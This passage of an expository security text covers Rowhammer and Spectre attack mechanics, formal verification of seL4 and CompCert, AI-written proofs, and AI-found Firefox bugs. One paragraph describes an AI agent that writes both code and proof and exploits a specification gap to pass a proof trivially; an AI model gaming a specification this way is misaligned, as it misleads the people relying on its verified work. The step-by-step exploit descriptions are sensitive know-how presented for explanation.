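In old applications the problem is often that nobody is responsible for the code anymore. In November 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an abandoned library that protects older websites against forged requests from other sites. The library rebuilt program objects from a visitor's data without checking that the data was genuine, which let an attacker run code on the server. This is a different kind of flaw from SQL injection and cross-site scripting. According to Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026), a patch was unlikely because the project had been inactive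 for many years, and researchers advised site owners to replace the library. Owners can do so only if they know it is there and still have someone who can change the application.

CISA puts more of the blame on software makers. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities belong to "stubborn weaknesses", which have been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. The agency blames their survival on failures of organizational culture rather than technical difficulty. This explanation fits a vendor that keeps selling new versions that paste user input into SQL queries. It fits an abandoned library less well, because no organization is left to improve.

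AI models that write code could spread safe habits to programmers who never learned them, but so far they avoid SQL injection much more reliably than cross-site scripting. Veracode (2026), a company that sells security testing, gave 18 models programming tasks in four languages. Their code was safe in 84 percent of the SQL injection tests but only 18 percent of the cross-site scripting tests. The four pass rates in the company's announcement average about 50 percent, well below its overall figure of 62 percent, so the categories must have had unequal weights or one of the numbers is wrong. The gap between the two classes is probably too large for such an error to explain. It would make sense if the models have learned to write a placeholder, which is nearly always the same, but not to choose among the escaping rules of a web page.

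## Rowhammer and speculative execution

Buffer overflows and SQL injection flaws start with a programmer's mistake. Rowhammer and the speculative-execution attacks Meltdown and Spectre also work against programs without such mistakes, because the flaw is in the memory chip or the processor. Memory chips of the type Rowhammer affects went on sale in 1970, but researchers first described the problem in detail in 2014. Since the mid-1990s, processors in ordinary PCs have run instructions early, based on predictions about which will be needed, but Meltdown and Spectre became public only in January 2018.

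### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form a grid, and all the cells in a row share a wire. To read anything in a row, the chip raises the voltage on this wire and copies the whole row into a buffer. It lowers the voltage again before it accesses another row in the same bank, or section of memory. Charge leaks from cells even when they are idle, so the memory controller has to refresh every row regularly by reading it and writing it back. In DDR3, the standard memory of the early 2010s, each row was refreshed every 64 milliseconds.

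Each change of voltage makes some cells in the neighboring rows leak charge slightly faster. Opening a row once does no harm, but if a program opens it often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. The tests caused bit flips in 110 modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. The weakest cells flipped after a nearby row was opened 139,000 times. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so this takes about 7 milliseconds, a ninth of the time between refreshes.

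Their attack program had six instructions. It read from two addresses in different rows of the same bank, removed both values from the processor's cache, and started again. Without the removal, later reads would have come from the cache instead of the memory chip. The program alternated between two rows because the chip can serve repeated reads of one row from its buffer without reopening the row. When the researchers read from a single address, no bits flipped. The program needed no special privileges and wrote nothing to memory, yet on one Intel machine it flipped nearly 23,000 bits over two runs.

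Denser chips made the problem worse. Manufacturers make cells smaller and pack them closer together to reduce the price per bit, but a smaller cell holds less charge, so less leakage is enough to flip its bit. Wires and cells also disturb each other more at short distances, and smaller structures vary more, so more cells are unusually weak.

By 2020 the number of openings needed had fallen to 4,800, according to *From Fleet to Lab* by Taneja and Qureshi (2026). That count is for each of the two rows next to the victim, so the fairer comparison with 139,000 is about 9,600, which is still a roughly fifteenfold drop in six years. Measurements of DDR5, the current generation, have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000, and the industry doesn't expect the number to fall below a few thousand.

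### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

An attacker still needs to flip a useful bit. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero, chose page tables, in which the operating system records which parts of physical memory a program may use. Their program first looked for a memory cell that flipped when hammered. The same cells tend to flip each time, so the program gave that piece of memory back to Linux and made Linux fill most of the machine's memory with page tables for the program. Hammering again flipped a bit in a page-table entry, which then pointed to a different place in memory, probably one of those page tables. The program could then edit its own permissions and read or change anything in memory.

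Seaborn and Dullien also escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that inspected a program's machine code before running it. A bit flip after the inspection could turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one. They wrote that Native Client "assumes that the hardware behaves correctly". Google responded by banning programs in Native Client from using the instruction that removes data from the cache, but an operating system could not stop ordinary programs from using it. Seaborn and Dullien worried that a web page might be able to hammer memory without this instruction, and by 2016 Daniel Gruss and colleagues had done so in JavaScript.

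### Defenses in memory chips and controllers

For computers already in use, the only practical defense was to refresh the memory more often. In *Retrospective*, a look back at the 2014 study he co-wrote, Mutlu (2023) recalls that almost all system makers did this, even though it slowed computers and used more energy.

Kim and colleagues had proposed a simpler defense, in which the controller doesn't have to count anything. Whenever a row opens, the controller refreshes its neighbors with a small probability p. If an attacker opens a row N times, the chance that the neighbors are never refreshed is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). For memory that fails after 3,000 openings, Taneja and Qureshi set p to 1/150, which makes the chance e^(−20), about two in a billion. An attacker can't predict when the controller will refresh a row. But the controller also performs these refreshes when nobody is attacking.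 Under continuous use, they take up 28 percent of the memory's bandwidth in a simple version and 3.5 percent in one that groups them.

Memory makers mostly relied on a counting method called Target Row Refresh (TRR), in which the chip tracks a few frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbors. The makers advertised their DDR4 chips as free of Rowhammer. In 2020 Mutlu and colleagues defeated TRR by hammering more rows at once than the chips could track. A year later they showed how to bypass the protection in every chip they tested.

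DDR5 resisted attacks for longer because its version of TRR has fewer gaps. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this version works and designed an attack that stays synchronized with the chip over thousands of refresh intervals. They made their results public in September 2025. The attack flipped bits in all 15 modules tested and gained full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All the modules came from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM maker, so the test doesn't show how other manufacturers' DDR5 would fare. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4 percent.

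A more reliable remedy is to count how often each row is opened. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes an approved standard for this, called PRAC, which current DDR5 systems don't support. Taneja and Qureshi put its slowdown at about 8.4 percent, even without an attack. Cloud companies have also begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so vulnerable DDR5 could remain in use for more than a decade.

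Microsoft has already put a different defense, called Sigries, into a server processor. It counts openings in small tables during normal use and switches to random refreshes when the tables overflow. Taneja and Qureshi make a plausible case that two secure methods can be insecure in combination. They argue that each method is safe only for a row that starts with no unrecorded openings, but a row may already have had hundreds when Sigries switches back to counting. By their calculation, an attacker who targets many parts of the memory in turn could cause a failure in about one second on average, compared with 13 years for random refreshes alone. They did not attack a real chip, they had to estimate the settings that Microsoft keeps secret, and they also propose a competing design.

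Graphics cards have the same weakness. After researchers in Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia card in July 2025, the company advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC reduces performance by roughly 10 percent. In April 2026 two teams used bit flips on graphics cards to take over the whole computer, including its main memory. *GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026) reports that one team flipped 1,171 bits on a consumer card and 202 on a workstation card. In September an attack called GPUThor defeated ECC on four Nvidia workstation cards (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026). ECC was always a doubtful defense because engineers designed it for accidental errors, and an attacker can try to flip more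 bits than it can repair.

Sims knew of no Rowhammer attack outside research. One likely reason is that criminals can usually find an easier way in, such as an unpatched SQL injection flaw. The risk is greater for cloud companies, which run programs from competing customers on the same memory.

### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor can execute hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a cache. When the next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the outcome and continues, which is called speculative execution. This saves time when the prediction is right. Otherwise, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

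*DualGuard* (2026) gives a well-known example of code that an attacker can exploit in this way:

`if (x < A_size) { y = B[A[x] * 4096]; }`

The check is there to stop the program from accessing memory outside the array A. Suppose A has 16 items and a secret is stored somewhere beyond them.

1. The attacker runs the code many times with values of x below 16, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
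2. The attacker gets `A_size` removed from the cache and runs the code with a much larger x, for which `A[x]` is one byte of the secret.
3. The processor has to wait for `A_size` before it can do the comparison. It predicts success and continues.
4. It reads the secret byte, say 83, and uses it to load item 83 × 4,096 of B. This puts a piece of B in the cache.
5. `A_size` arrives and the check fails. The processor discards `y`, but the piece of B stays in the cache.
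6. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places in B that the byte could have selected. One is much faster than the others, which shows that the byte was 83.

The factor of 4,096 spaces the 256 places far enough apart that loading one doesn't bring another into the cache. An attacker repeats the procedure for each byte of the secret. This is a timing side channel, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

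### Meltdown and Spectre

The procedure above is Spectre variant 1. Meltdown leaks data through the cache in the same way, but the attacker doesn't have to mislead the predictor. Operating systems used to keep their own memory in every program's address space, marked as forbidden. When a program tried to read it, an affected processor produced an error, but *PerSpectron* (2026) explains that the processor acted on the permission check so late that the following instructions could already have used the forbidden value and left a trace in the cache.

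Meltdown had a fairly clean fix. *ret2spec* (2018) describes it as a bug in the part of Intel's processors that executes instructions out of order. Operating systems moved their memory to a separate address space, where programs could no longer reach it even speculatively. Intel later corrected the hardware.

Spectre is harder to fix because the predictor is working as designed, and processors from Intel, AMD and Arm all depend on prediction for their speed. An attacker can cause the processor to mispredict the result of a bounds check. In Spectre variant 2, the attacker manipulates the prediction of where a jump will go, so the processor briefly runs a fragment of the victim's code that the attacker has chosen.

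Defenders have responded with many partial measures. Compilers can add instructions that stop speculation or make an out-of-range address harmless. Operating systems and processors can clear the predictor or keep one program's predictions separate from another's. Browsers can run each website in its own process. Davoli, Bognar and colleagues (2026) consider a common software protection against variant 1 effective, but limited in scope, error-prone and high in overhead. They propose a new processor instruction that would let developers protect selected operations.

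The fixes slow some kinds of work much more than others. In Intel's tests in January 2018, the first fixes for both flaws slowed its newest desktop processors by about 6 percent and a model from 2015 by about 8 percent. Separating the operating system's memory slows a program mainly when it calls the operating system often. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, expected this fix to slow the company's servers by between 0.1 and 6 percent. Google reported that putting each website in its own process increased Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13 percent.

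### New variants in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to find ways around the defenses against variant 2.

| Attack | Year | Processors | What the defense had relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Solo | 2025 | Intel | Only code outside the kernel would mislead the kernel's predictions |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Intel | The processor would always record which privilege level a prediction came from |
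| VMScape | 2025 | AMD, all Zen generations up to Zen 5 | The predictor would keep a cloud customer's virtual machine apart from its host |
| TONTOU | 2026 | Intel and AMD, with a complete attack on AMD Zen 2 | Nothing hostile would happen between clearing the predictor and using it |
| Branch Target Reuse | 2026 | Intel, AMD and Arm, with complete attacks on Intel | Predictions would not outlast the code they came from |

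Some of these attacks exploit errors in a defense, while others exploit the limits of its design. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, 2025) reports that Intel's 2018 hardware protection contained a race condition, so its result depended on which of two events happened first. A manufacturer can correct such an error. *Intel releases urgent patches for new Spectre variant* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) explains that Training Solo would work even if the isolation were perfect, because the attacker gets the kernel to mistrain its own predictor.

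In TONTOU, two researchers at MIT used the short interval between clearing the predictor and the next prediction, which is only two instructions long in one AMD defense. An ordinary Linux program can schedule frequent timer interrupts, and if one lands in the interval, the code that handles it can refill the predictor with harmful entries. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* reports that the attack read the kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92 percent accuracy. It found the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, and the successful attempts took 18 minutes on average. AMD issued a patch. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that Intel plans no further fix because it believes a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

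Branch Target Reuse exploits just-in-time compilers, which browsers and the Linux kernel use to produce machine code while a program runs. When such a compiler replaces old code with new code, the processor may still store the destination of a jump in the old code. It then briefly jumps to the wrong place in the new code, sometimes the middle of an instruction, where the same bytes have a different meaning. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives leak rates of 5.7 and 5.4 kilobytes per second on two types of Intel core, about a thousand times faster than TONTOU. The researchers recovered the administrator's password hash from Linux. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, lists AMD and Arm processors as exposed too. Linux developers and Oracle have released mitigations.

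An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to use either of the 2026 attacks. That is hard on a private laptop, but cloud companies rent this ability to anyone, and browsers give a limited form of it to every website.

### What the programmer's model leaves out

A programmer works with a simplified model of the machine. The instruction set specifies the result of each instruction, and memory is supposed to keep a value until something overwrites it. Kim and colleagues express the expectation about memory as two rules, that reading should change nothing and that writing should change only the address written to. The model leaves out charge leakage and the time an instruction takes, so a program that is correct in the model can still be insecure on the chip.

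This helps explain why ordinary testing missed both problems. *Triosecuris* (2026) notes that caches and predictors are outside the instruction set and should not affect a program's results. A program under a Spectre attack still returns the right answers, so a test that compares answers will pass. Rowhammer does produce wrong values, but ordinary programs rarely trigger it because the cache serves most repeated reads.

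Manufacturers, however, had already been dealing with disturbance between cells since the first commercial DRAM chip, and they screened their products for it. Intel was filing patents on "row hammer" by 2012. The industry at first treated it as a reliability problem, and an error that almost never occurs in normal use can seem acceptable if nobody is trying to cause it. The research was also slow to win acceptance. One conference rejected the study by Kim and colleagues in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next conference voted against it.

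There had been broader warnings about hardware for decades. In their 1974 evaluation of Multics, Karger and Schell used a program to test the hardware's protections repeatedly and found a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check. In 1995 Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell analyzed Intel's 80x86 processors and described design features and errors that could undermine secure systems. They argued that hardware protection received much less scrutiny than software, and that this was becoming harder to justify as processors grew more complex. That same year, Intel introduced the Pentium Pro, its first PC processor with out-of-order speculative execution.

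Timing attacks were well known too. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computer takes for a cryptographic operation can reveal the secret key, and by 2005 several researchers had recovered keys by timing the cache. So the last step of Spectre, timing the cache, was more than a decade old in 2018. People had overlooked that work the processor discards could also change the cache. Kocher was among the people who found Spectre, and several groups discovered Meltdown independently at about the same time, which suggests that the earlier research had made these discoveries easier.

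Memory-safe languages don't solve the problem, because the processor also predicts the outcome of the bounds checks that prevent overflows in Rust and Java. Some old classes of vulnerability reappear during speculation. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* describes an attack in which a mispredicted check lets the processor write past a buffer and temporarily replace a return address. The processor then speculatively runs a chain of code fragments, much like the return-oriented programming of 2007. AMD regards this as an extension of Spectre variant 1, not a new vulnerability. According to Spider's Web's *Nowa metoda ataku na procesory. Wykorzystuje funkcję, która miała przyspieszać komputer* (2026), the discoverers of Branch Target Reuse compare it to a use-after-free because the prediction remains after the code is gone.

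Mathematical proofs that software is correct have the same limit, since they also start from a model of the machine. Researchers can add the missing behavior to the model. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) describes a tool that assumes the processor mispredicts every branch, and either finds a leak or proves there is none. This is an improvement, but the proof covers only the kinds of speculation in the model, and manufacturers don't fully document their predictors. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* presents new Spectre attacks based on two widely used features with little public documentation.

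The list of known vulnerability classes is probably incomplete, even for hardware that has been sold for decades. In 2023 Mutlu and colleagues described RowPress, in which an attacker disturbs neighboring cells by keeping a row open for a long time instead of opening it repeatedly. Taneja and Qureshi exclude RowPress from their security analysis because a memory controller can counter it separately by closing rows sooner. That may be enough, but anyone who combines the two defenses would need to check that they are secure together.

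## The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

The Rust compiler checks a few properties of every program, such as memory safety. Formal verification can establish almost everything a single program does, but it takes far more work. It starts from a specification, which states in mathematical language what the program should do, and an implementation, which is the code itself. People then write a proof that the specification allows every possible behavior of the code, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

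### What a proof establishes

Gernot Heiser, a leader of the project that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, explains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) how much a proof of correctness depends on the specification. Suppose the specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers asks only for a list of the same length in increasing order. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets this specification. If we add that every number in the output must occur in the input, the function may still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each new condition makes the proof longer, even though a correct sorting function needs no changes.

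The finished proof covers every input. Testing can't do this, since even a list of ten 64-bit numbers has 2^640 possible values.

The proof for a kernel usually uses a method called refinement, which compares two descriptions of the same system, here the specification and the C code. The specification might describe the programs waiting for the processor as a list, while the C code stores them as records scattered across memory, each with the addresses of the next and previous records. The verifiers define what it means for the memory to match the list, and prove that the two match when the system starts. They then prove that whenever the two match and the C code performs an operation, the specification allows an operation after which they match again. By induction, the C code can never do anything the specification forbids.

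Most of the work goes into proving invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every operation. For example, the "previous" address in each record must point to the right record. Any other part of the kernel could break this rule by writing to the wrong place in memory, so the verifiers must prove that none does.

### Verifying seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel follows its specification. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and worked in two stages, from an abstract specification to a detailed design and from there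 to the C code.

| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Design and prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proofs about seL4 itself | 165,000 lines | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools and reusable libraries | Most of another 35,000 lines | 9 person-years |

Heiser (2009) put the cost of the seL4 project at $6 million, or about $690 per line of C. Ordinary embedded software cost roughly $20 to $40 per line at the time. But by an industry rule of thumb, certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs about $10,000 per line, or $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take 8 person-years including the proof, twice the standard estimate for an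 unverified one.

Testing and early use had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or updates that somebody had forgotten to make everywhere, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. Testing had been fairly light, so a mature kernel would probably have fewer such errors.

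The seL4 proof rules out buffer overflows and null-pointer errors in the verified code, even though the code is in C. It also rules out infinite loops and missing checks on requests from programs, which a memory-safe language does not prevent.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three proofs that researchers later added. The first proves integrity, which means that a program can't change data unless the system's access policy allows it. The second proves confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn about another program without permission. The third proves that the machine code does what the C code says, so users don't have to trust the compiler. When the article appeared, seL4 ran on several types of processor, but only ARMv7 had the full set of proofs.

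### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted.

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | An error on entry to the kernel could corrupt its data |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a valid state | Every later guarantee would start from a false premise |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor could use outdated data or permissions |
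| No device misuses direct access to memory | A faulty network driver could have its card overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | A bit could flip in memory |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (confidentiality only) | A program could learn a secret from timing |

The developers know the last assumption is false. Their proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not how long operations take, so Spectre doesn't contradict it. The proofs of correctness and integrity also still hold, because Spectre leaves a program's results unchanged. But anyone who relies on seL4 to keep one customer's encryption keys from another still needs separate defenses against timing attacks.

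Meltdown shows that a proven property can turn out to be undesirable. One invariant that Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 was that the kernel's memory is present in every program's address space. This was normal and harmless in their model of the machine, but on many Intel processors it made Meltdown possible.

Rowhammer is potentially worse for seL4 than Spectre, because all the proofs assume that memory keeps its contents. A flipped bit in a page table could let a program write to memory that, according to the integrity proof, it can never change.

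### The helicopter tests

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS, tested whether seL4 could protect a real vehicle from attack. In 2013 a team of professional hackers broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they wanted.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, whose software had run as one large application on Linux. They put the camera software in a separate copy of Linux, confined by seL4. They also moved the communication and mission-control software out of Linux and rewrote it in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers had six weeks to attack the new version and failed.

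DARPA next gave the attackers access to the camera partition, as if they had already broken into it. They had full administrator rights there and all the code and documentation, but they still couldn't reach the rest of the system. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot while compromised camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not make the flight unsafe.

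These tests are good evidence that isolation can contain an attacker, especially since the hackers started from inside the system. But the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the engineers also divided the software into partitions and replaced much of it. Those changes might have stopped the same hackers even on an unverified kernel. The system's builders acknowledge that the argument connecting the proofs to the security of the whole vehicle was still informal, although DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition.

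The team also left some attacks out of scope, such as simple radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make a drone fail. The drone may crash even if the kernel delivers such a command exactly as specified.

### CompCert and random testing

A proof about C code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler makes a mistake. The seL4 team dealt with this by checking the machine code after each compilation. CompCert, a C compiler developed in France by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, instead comes with a proof about the compiler itself, which has to be written only once.

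The proof shows semantic preservation, which means that if a C program has a defined meaning and CompCert successfully compiles it, the machine code does only what the C program allows. CompCert translates a program in many small steps, each of which produces a version in a slightly lower-level language. Leroy's team defined each language mathematically and proved that each step preserves the program's behavior, so the whole translation does too.

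The condition about a defined meaning matters for security because a buffer overflow is undefined behavior in C. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a program that overflows a buffer. CompCert can't remove vulnerabilities the programmer wrote, but it should not add new ones.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. A compiler whose number differed from the rest was probably wrong.

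"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs, 79 of them in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes bugs in CompCert too, but almost all of them were outside the proof. Six caused CompCert to produce wrong code without warning. All six were in the front end, which first reads and simplifies the C program and which Leroy's team had not verified. Two more came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert produced numbers that were too large and the next tool in the chain rejected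 them.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's verified middle end, which optimizes the program, but they found middle-end errors in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to their bug reports partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it generated wrong code.

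This is some of the best evidence that verification works, because outsiders did the testing and used the same method on every compiler. Csmith also concentrates on the middle end, where the proof should help most, but the programs it generated contained no floating-point numbers or strings. CompCert also performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so it would probably have had fewer bugs even without a proof.

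### Bugs at the edge of the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to coordinate despite crashes and lost messages. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

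| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program if something interrupted it |
| Specification | 2 | A specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |

One of the 11 was a command injection flaw in Verdi. A client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would run both. This is the same mistake as SQL injection. Verdi's machine-checked proof covered what the server did with a request after reading it, but the code that split the incoming text into requests was unverified.

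The systems were prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified products fail. Still, the bugs were concentrated in connecting code, specifications and tools that typically came to a few hundred lines. A small team can review and test that much code thoroughly. The researchers built tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Where people use verified software

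Cryptographic libraries are probably the most widely used verified software. Firefox has included routines from the verified library HACL* since 2017, and Chrome's cryptographic library contains arithmetic code that the tool Fiat Cryptography generated along with a proof of correctness. Cryptography is well suited to verification because a published standard defines the correct result for every input. The routines are also short, rarely change and depend on little other code.

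CompCert is a commercial product, and companies use seL4 in aircraft and internet-connected devices. In a newer DARPA program, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing drone software unchanged inside a virtual machine on seL4, though only in a simulated mission. As with the Little Bird, the verified kernel separates large pieces of unverified software.

Verifying a whole system is much harder because the effort grows faster than the system does. Heiser cites a 2015 study in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement to prove. If this holds for larger systems, a kernel with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need a proof a hundred times as long, which would take about 1,100 person-years. If its designers could split it into ten independent parts of equal size, the total would fall to 110 person-years. But the parts of a kernel depend heavily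 on one another. Heiser doubts that anyone could divide even seL4 in this way, and Linux has several thousand times as much code.

Developers also have to update the proof when the code changes. A small, self-contained addition to seL4 took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Another change affected under 5 percent of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a year of work. Linux developers make many changes every day, so they would need a way to repair proofs with much less work.

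### AI-written proofs and the specification

AI models may help write such proofs. The task suits them because the proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model's mistakes waste only computing time. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a system for proofs about consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree. A language model drafts a proof, and an automatic tool called Sledgehammer tries to repair the steps that fail. The system then returns any remaining errors to the model for another attempt.

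General-purpose AI agents can now also do this kind of work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperformed systems with hand-designed proof strategies in the proof assistant Coq. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), agents translated proofs about programming languages, some written by human experts and some by AI, into a form that Isabelle can check.

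seL4 has become a test for these methods too, for example in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of the difficulty, in which language models struggled with a theorem about seL4's invariants. The human proof is a list of commands in a style common in software verification, and such proofs typically rely on tactics and intermediate results that developers prepared for the purpose. Even if a model could prove every theorem in seL4, it would have the benefit of invariants that people had already discovered. For a new kernel it would have to find them itself, and the search for invariants was a large part of the original effort. So success on seL4's existing theorems would not tell us how much AI reduces the cost of a new verified system.

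In 2025 Heiser saw almost no chance that automatic provers, which search for a proof without human guidance, would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. His forecast may not apply to AI agents, because they write the kind of step-by-step proof that people wrote for seL4.

AI could greatly reduce the work needed to build a verified kernel. If AI had written all of seL4's proofs, the specification, design and code would have taken people about 2.5 person-years, less than the 4 person-years that the standard estimate gives for an unverified kernel. This ignores the time people would spend directing the AI. Working on the proofs also helped people find mistakes. The first stage led to some 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the detailed design, about half of them because of bugs. If nobody follows the proof closely, people will need another way to notice when the specification is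 wrong.

An AI agent that writes both the code and the proof could also exploit a gap in the specification. If the specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order and the same length as the input, a function that returns 0, 1, 2, and so on up to that length satisfies it. The proof is easy, and the proof assistant would accept it because it is valid. People can look for such gaps by proving general properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity, but they still have to decide which properties matter.

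Much ordinary software has no precise specification. Yang and colleagues gave this as the reason verification tools could not catch many compiler bugs, even though compilers are among the best-understood programs. A specification for a web browser would need exact rules for what each script and website may do. Alignment has no comparable specification either. As proofs become less work to write, they will probably spread first to software that already has an exact standard, such as code for cryptography and file formats.

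## Firefox in 2026 and the AI search for old bugs

Nobody is likely to verify a whole web browser soon, so browser makers have to keep finding and fixing flaws in existing code. Firefox, Mozilla's browser, is a good test of how far this can go. Much of it is decades-old C++ code, and anyone can read the source. Fuzzers and security researchers had searched it for years before AI models found hundreds of flaws they had missed.

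### The fixes month by month

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April.

The rise began when the AI company Anthropic searched Firefox with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that this search led to 22 CVEs, 14 of them for high-severity bugs, and found 90 other bugs. Mozilla released Firefox 148, which contained most of the fixes, on February 24 (Mozilla, 2026). Firefox 150 followed in April. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

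OpenAI began to appear in the credits that summer. Mozilla credited one OpenAI researcher with three entries in July (Mozilla, 2026), five in August (Mozilla, 2026) and none on September 1 (Mozilla, 2026). Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counts nine flaws reported by OpenAI in Firefox 158 and 41 in Firefox 159, 34 of the latter credited to OpenAI's bug-hunting agent, Codex Security. Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the flaws in Firefox 159, but they use AI models too, so the credits don't show how many flaws AI found.

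In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model had found 81 high-severity Firefox flaws that earlier AI searches missed. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* adds that it also showed 30 known issues to be more serious than Mozilla had thought.

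Mozilla's public advisories don't match these totals well. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026) lists only 41 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150, because Mozilla used to group memory-safety flaws found by its own staff under a few CVEs. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains that each flaw now gets a separate entry. The table below also uses counts from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) and Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026).

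| Release | Date | Entries | Flaws found by Mozilla's staff | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 145 | November 11, 2025 | 16 | Grouped | Cybersecurity Help |
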